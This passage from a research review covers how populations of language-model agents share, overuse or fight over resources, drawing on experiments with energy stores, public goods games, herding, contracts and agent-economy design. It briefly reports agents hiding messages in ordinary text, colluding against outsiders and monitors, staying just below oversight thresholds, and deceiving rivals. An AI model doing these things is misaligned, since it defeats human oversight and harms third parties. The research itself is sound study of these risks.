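The agents preserved the store when they could do so without giving anything up. In the last row, they practically emptied the store in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The agents therefore did better than households that never held back, but not by enough to save the store.

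Selfishness alone does not explain why the language models drained the store. The researchers calculated that selfish households under the same physical rules would preserve it for their own benefit if they valued each later round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models' behaviour thus resembled impatience, but it may have come from errors about how the store refills or from a failure to plan.

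More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose shortfall in the last row fell from 46% to 10%. The results for GPT and Grok did not change significantly. The experiment is a poor model of a real battery because it has four identical agents, no communication and an invented formula for renewal. However, its comparison between levels of scarcity is strong because only the rate of renewal changed, while demand and instructions stayed the same.

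### Users who copy what pays

Unlike the households, the owners in a study by Willis and colleagues could replace their agents, and they copied whatever had worked well for someone else. Vallinder and Hughes had applied similar selection to language-model strategies in 2024, but in small populations playing two-player games. Reputations and tit-for-tat are harder to use in larger games, where an agent sees only how many others cooperated.

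Calling a language model for every decision by hundreds of agents would be expensive. Willis and colleagues instead asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They requested half of the strategies with words such as "altruistic" and the other half with words such as "selfish". This produced 9,216 programs for three games of 20 rounds:

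- **Public goods.** Contributions double in value and everyone receives an equal share, whether or not they contributed.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and nobody does otherwise.
- **Common resource.** Players harvest a little or a lot from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes a lot in the first round, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

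The researchers first tested groups of 4 to 256 strategies, with each group drawn from a single model. Results generally got worse as the share of selfish strategies rose. But in the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies still cooperated enough for the group to do well, while groups of mostly selfish GPT strategies earned almost the lowest possible total. In the common resource game, even a group of 64 altruistic Gemini strategies reached only half of the possible range.

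In the imitation experiment, 512 simulated users each had a model and an attitude. After a few games in groups of 4 or 64, each user looked at one other user's earnings and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−difference in earnings))

where earnings run from 0 to 1. A user who earned 0.2 less than the other would copy with probability 55%. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare measured from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

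| Game | Altruistic users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Altruistic users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Large groups drifted towards selfish strategies and poor results in all three games. Copying also spread the program that was worst for the group. In groups of 64 playing the public goods game, 65% of users ended up with GPT's selfish strategies, which had done badly when playing only each other.

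Part of the effect comes from the rules. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so a contributor loses nearly twice as much in the larger group. The results therefore reflect how group size changes incentives as much as how language models behave in large groups. Each program could respond to earlier rounds but could not rewrite its strategy during a game, and the simulated users responded only to earnings. Willis and colleagues treat the results as a sign of where such pressure leads, not as a forecast, and note that the results depend on how strongly users react to differences in earnings.

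### Following the crowd

Only the users, not the programs, copy one another in the preceding experiment. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models herd, using 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some conditions, agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

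For each model, one population of 1,440 agents never saw these counts. Eight separate populations of 720 agents each saw them with the songs in random order, and another eight saw them with the most popular songs first. When agents could see the counts, small early differences grew and different songs succeeded in different populations, whereas the same songs should succeed in every population if agents relied on their own judgement. Unpredictability here means how much a song's share of the recommendations differed between populations. Models without built-in reasoning were nearly twice as unpredictable as reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the five reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people when the list put the most popular songs first.

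Unpredictability also fell as models' scores on a general test of ability rose, with a correlation of about −0.7. Since the reasoning models tended to score higher, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

The human figures come from an experiment published in 2006, in which people downloaded real songs. In 15 of the experiment's 16 populations, later choices moved closer to what people chose without seeing the counts. The language models showed no consistent correction like this. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, since the language models only read lyrics.

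The song-recommendation study shows that stronger models are less inclined to follow others. That does not by itself make them better at sharing a limited resource, because nobody loses when several agents recommend the same song. The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment wasted capacity even though they saw no other agents to follow.

### Populations that flip

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether a population of agents responds gradually to incentives. He published his predictions and rules of analysis before the runs. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Three payments influenced them:

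- a reward that peaked at position 12, where it was worth 12 × g
- a bonus of γ at position 0, which represented the behaviour an overseer wanted
- an extra payment for being in the same place as neighbouring agents.

Qian wanted to test a formula that predicts how far agents stray from position 0, but the formula applies only if they stay spread out. In all 72 runs, they gathered in one place or a few places close together. An even scatter would give their positions a variance of 21.25, but the variance never exceeded 4.85. Qian's rules required at least 5.31 for a valid test, so the experiment could not show whether the formula was correct.

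Whenever the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every run. Otherwise they mostly gathered at or near position 12. When the two were similar, identical settings could lead to either result. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven populations gathered near position 12 and one near position 0.

From this starting point, raising the bonus by 0.5 had no effect, while lowering g by 0.5 moved all eight populations to position 0. Qian concludes that an incentive either flips such a population or does nothing, and calls this reading exploratory. But the first change only raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5, still below the peak reward of 8.4, while the second cut the peak reward from 8.4 to 2.4. A single agent that always took the best-paid position would flip at the same point. The split between populations with identical settings is better evidence of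 a group effect, but Qian paid the agents to stay together, so it is weak evidence of how they would divide a scarce resource.

Another part of the study did involve a limited resource, a shared pool of money. Three copies of the model bet on the same event. One had a perfect signal, and the others had signals that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. In a second market, two agents had the same information and should have ended up equally rich, but they finished far apart in two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents bet everything they had, so a single difference between their bets could permanently ruin one of them.

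### Copies, mixtures and stronger models

Most of these experiments use copies of one model, although competing owners may well choose different ones.

| Experiment | Models in a group | Did stronger models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson | Not clearly stated | Worse, but the comparison was not controlled |
| Johnson | Six small models from three families | Not tested |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Copies | No clear pattern |
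| Ilami and Heydari | Copies | Not tested |
| *Draining the Energy Commons* | Copies | More reasoning helped one model of three |
| Willis and colleagues | Copies in the first test, three makers' models in the imitation test | Not tested |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Copies with different personas | Better |
| Qian | Copies | Different failure |

The entry for Qian refers to two earlier attempts with a much smaller model. In one, the agents stayed scattered almost at random and ignored the incentives. The copies of Opus 4.8 understood the incentives and all responded in the same way.

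Only Johnson's experiment and the imitation test clearly combine models from different developers, and neither gives much reason to think that such variety protects a shared resource. In Johnson's groups, one of the two OPT models consistently joined the Pythia models instead of the other OPT model, which Johnson attributes to its disposition rather than its origin. In the imitation test, users could choose among three companies' models and still drifted towards selfish ones. Copies of the same model do not always agree either, as the language-model investors in the fund experiment showed. Variety matters only if the agents respond differently to the same situation, as with language-model sellers, and using models from different developers does not guarantee that.

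Whether stronger models do better depends on the kind of mistake agents tend to make in a task. In the song experiment, the mistake was to trust the crowd, and better models relied more on their own judgement. In the server experiment, each agent's judgement was reasonable, but problems arose because all the agents reached the same conclusion. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used more reasoning in that experiment than the other three models, yet without random numbers they left the small server as idle as Claude Haiku 5.5 did. Sol did much better once each agent had its own random number, but so did Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which used hardly any reasoning.

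## Do the dynamics carry over to generally capable systems?

More capable agents could make shared resources more stable, less stable, or prone to new kinds of failure. A fair comparison would keep a channel's capacity and number of users fixed, replace every simple program with one that can reason about the others, and check whether overload and harmful competition become more or less common. In practice, better agents also attract more users, so total harm could grow even if each agent handled congestion better than its predecessor.

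Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict is when agents with different goals end up with one outcome although another would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders. The researchers expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Separately owned agents that share two servers face a mixture of miscoordination and conflict, because each wants its own job done first, but none gains when all crowd onto one server and leave the other idle.

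### Faster than people can react

A mistake can spread before anyone intervenes if agents act faster than people can correct them and owners who slow their agents down lose out to competitors. Hammond and colleagues make this argument, as do Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). The DeepMind team expects personal AI assistants to negotiate with one another faster than any human could follow. Both groups cite the Flash Crash as a warning.

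The crash supports only part of the argument. Trading programs acted faster than their owners could respond, but the E-mini stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause. A language model that reasons before it acts is also much slower than a trading program that responds within milliseconds.

In Huberman and Hogg's model, deciding more often is as destabilising as receiving older information. General capability therefore adds to the risk of instability mainly when owners hand these systems decisions that people used to make slowly.

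### Few models, shared mistakes

Few companies can afford to train leading models, so agents with different owners often run on the same model. Hammond and colleagues expect such agents to share weaknesses and biases. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the two showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent evaluators would.

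Suppose two employers assess the same qualified applicants. A program wrongly rejects 10% of them and a human assessor 20%, so each employer prefers the program. But if both use it, they reject the same 10%, whereas two independent human assessors would both reject only 4%.

The size of the loss is in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how bad the outcome can get in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

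Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Using models from different developers may do little to prevent correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures overstate the problem, however, because the measured errors include the effect of chance. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake.

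Shared errors cause overload only if they lead agents to act alike at the same time. Copies of one model did this in the server experiments, but in the simulated investment fund some copies stayed and others left. Using copies of one model may be a bigger problem for oversight than for overload. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when copies check each other's work, a shared failure looks like agreement. A human supervisor then sees several confident confirmations and no warning.

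### Learning from a world that keeps changing

An agent learns from the other agents it has met, and what it has learned can become wrong when their owners improve them. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a negotiating agent that becomes dangerously overconfident after practising against too few tactics.

They also ran a small driving experiment in which two ordinary GPT-3.5 models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Each model had learned a rule that works among drivers who share it. However, the test used old models with fixed training, and a single message about which side to use might have prevented most of the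 failures.

Narrow programs are weak evidence for how generally capable systems adapt. A Q-learning seller needs many thousands of rounds to change its behaviour, whereas a language model can do so after reading one sentence. The language model may recover sooner when conditions change, but it can also make larger sudden shifts in behaviour.

The theorems on learning agents suggest that chaos becomes more common as groups grow. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) has since found that tiny rounding differences can grow chaotically inside a single language model. These differences arise because adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order varies between machines. The paper suggests that such differences cause many failures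 in teams of cooperating agents.

That is different from chaos created by competition between owners, which none of the resource-sharing experiments with language models has demonstrated. As *Chaos in reason* (2026) explains, the usual test for chaos is whether the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a tiny difference grows, is positive. If the exponent is 0.1 per round, a difference doubles about every seven rounds. Chaos would be hard to detect in a real group, because agents that choose partly at random drift apart even without it.

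### Competition between designs

Owners keep the agents that earn the most. If aggressive or deceptive agents earn more, they will spread, even if no owner meant to build them. Hammond and colleagues consider this plausible, especially where owners judge agents by how much they outperform rivals.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, made a stronger argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March 2021. He tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process", such as a war or an economy, continues much the same whichever agents carry out its parts. In one story, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they need nothing from anyone else. Competitive pressure to produce drives them, so making one company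 behave better would not stop the process.

One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders could also automate and compete, and it would have no reason to use its wealth against them. The stories show how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is.

Evidence from narrow programs supports part of Critch's diagnosis. On blockchains, changes to the rules mattered more than better bots, so regulation can affect a process that is insensitive to its participants.

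In tests with language models, selection did not always favour aggression. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successful strategies passed to later generations of agents. Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often stayed below 60%.

Reasoning does not reliably make agents more cooperative either. It reduced cooperation in the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025).

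### Agreements that someone enforces

Capable agents might avoid destructive competition by making agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models in four games for two or three players. In each game, everyone does better if all cooperate, but selfish players have a reason not to.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Suppose they sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

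The researchers compared contracts with other arrangements. A mediator is a program that plays for everyone who delegates to it, under rules the players know in advance. Agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and then voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users switched to more successful models.

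| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, whose past choices are visible | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their partners' histories also visible | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without repeated play, mediators or contracts, almost every model defected, whether or not it reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Competition between models made these poor results slightly worse. When one of the three arrangements was in place, competition produced almost full cooperation, so its effect depends on which agreements are possible.

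This is the best evidence that general capability could reduce harmful competition, but the experiment made cooperation easier by using tiny groups and software that enforced every contract. Universal defection also remained an equilibrium under all the arrangements. Sharing a limited resource is harder in one respect, because some agents must wait while others proceed, so a contract would have to compensate those that wait.

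The power to make binding commitments can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues note that it makes threats more credible. For example, ransomware victims are more likely to pay if the attacker can guarantee to restore their data.

### Foresight and communication

Looking ahead shortened or ended price wars between Q-learning sellers, and it could remove some of the swings that late reports cause. In the channel example, a program that assumed the others had also reacted to the late report could work out that demand had already fallen from 120 to 100 and that no second cut was needed. The program would be wrong if half of the others had ignored the report, since demand would still be 110.

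Agents can also use foresight against others, as the simulated traders did when they planned bubbles. They could use communication the same way, for example by falsely announcing that a server they are competing for is full.

### Randomising on purpose

A capable agent might recognise that it is in a crowding game and choose at random, with odds that spread the group over the available capacity. In a similar argument from decision theory, Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1983 that a player facing a near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning for AI agents built on the same model. Copies that all make the same choice in a crowding game do badly, but they can do well by using the same odds and randomising independently.

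GPT-6.1 Sol came close to doing this when Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own random number between 0 and 1. In one test, Sol's agents never chose the small server when their number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 cases when it was higher. Sol could use the random numbers it was given but did not generate its own. An agent that can run code could easily generate one if it realised that it needed to.

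In the games run by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes picked an action at random to stay unpredictable, even though it had identified one action as best whatever the other players did.

Even an agent that understands the game cannot choose the right odds without knowing the capacity and the number of users, and the devices in Johnson's hospital ward have neither figure.

### Owners who step in

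Owners can replace agents that do badly, and they sometimes fix shared problems, as when programmers repaired TCP within a few years of the first congestion collapse. But two Wikipedia bots reverted each other for two and a half years before anyone noticed, and trading firms that intervened during the Flash Crash made it worse by withdrawing their offers.

Intervention works best when an owner can see the problem and gains by acting alone to fix it. The simulation by Tewolde and colleagues met these conditions when agreements were available, because users who switched to more cooperative models earned more. For many shared resources, the conditions do not hold, because an agent can do well for its owner while the system overloads.

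### Agents that cooperate against outsiders

Agents that overcome all these difficulties could become a problem for everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with contracts, mediators or enough repetition, players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. This result depends only on the players' preferences, so it applies to two sellers that both prefer the monopoly price to the competitive one, whatever their customers prefer. A contract that fines overuse can protect a server, and the same kind of contract can hold a cartel together by fining sellers that cut prices.

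More capable models also used these arrangements better. With mediators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, while GPT-4o earned 24%. If this ability carries over to markets, more capable sellers will keep prices high more easily. That remains untested, and buyers may also have capable agents that could immediately switch to a cheaper seller.

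Greater capability could also make collusion harder to detect. Agents may hide messages in ordinary-looking text, or act together without messages because they run on the same model. Hammond and colleagues also worry that safety methods in which one AI system checks another may fail if the two systems cooperate.

### Designing an economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose designing markets for AI agents before such markets emerge by accident. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where agents trade, and "permeability" to mean how strongly events inside and outside that economy affect each other. They expect the current path to lead to a vast, highly permeable economy, in which a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. A separate currency for agents could help contain such a crash.

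One proposal for allocating scarce resources such as computing power is to hold auctions in which each user's agent starts with the same number of credits. Suppose two users have 100 credits each and both want a fast computing slot at noon. If one agent wins with a bid of 70, its user gets the slot and keeps 30 credits, while the other user keeps all 100. The result passes what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the envy test if neither user would rather have what the other ended up with.

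Equal credits do not make agents equally good at bidding, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. One person could also pose as many users unless the market checks that each account belongs to a different human. The most doubtful assumption is that anyone can keep such an economy separate from the outside world. No single actor controls how much passes between the two, and an economy with no outside effect would be useless.

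A few months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) considered groups of specialised agents that together reach general intelligence, though no single agent has it. They proposed four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. The market rules include small taxes on interactions and deposits that agents forfeit if they cause harm. Circuit breakers would range from charging individual fast agents more to pausing the whole market.

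Experience with narrow programs partly supports the taxes, since bots used less of Base's capacity after it raised its minimum fee. Capable agents may find ways around other measures. Tomašev and colleagues expect such agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, and therefore want some triggers to be secret and changeable. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so agents that skip them could win business from agents that don't.

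The four layers provide strong protection only if they do not all fail in the same way. That is hard to guarantee if the traders, the AI systems that monitor them and the AI judges that settle their disputes run on a few similar models. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful system, because regulators can observe what agents do to each other more easily than what happens inside a model.

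### Staggered updates, smaller steps and pauses

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could control how agents adapt in the most important systems. Regulators might synchronise or stagger updates, limit the size and frequency of learning steps, or cap the number of agents that interact. They could also pause the agents or return them to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold.

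Staggering updates made the crowd more stable in the mathematical model of two routes. A company whose AI model runs many agents could release a new version to a few of them at a time. But in Brown and MacKay's pricing model, sellers charge less when they all set prices at the same time than when one is faster, so buyers would benefit from synchronised updates.

Limits on learning steps restrict only the changes in behaviour that come from training. Language-model agents also respond to what they read. In the traffic experiment, a one-sentence warning crowded nearly all of them onto one road, and a limit on training would not have prevented this. Regulators would have to limit how quickly agents change their actions. Even then, some cycles, like those of the three bidding programs, would slow down but not stop.

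Pauses suit activities that can wait, such as trading on an exchange, which can stop for five seconds, but not urgent ones, such as sending alarms on a hospital ward. Returning agents to earlier strategies helps only if those strategies still suit current conditions, which other owners may have changed. All of these measures also require someone with authority over every owner's agents. A stock exchange has that authority over the trading it hosts, but nobody has it over all the programs that use the internet.
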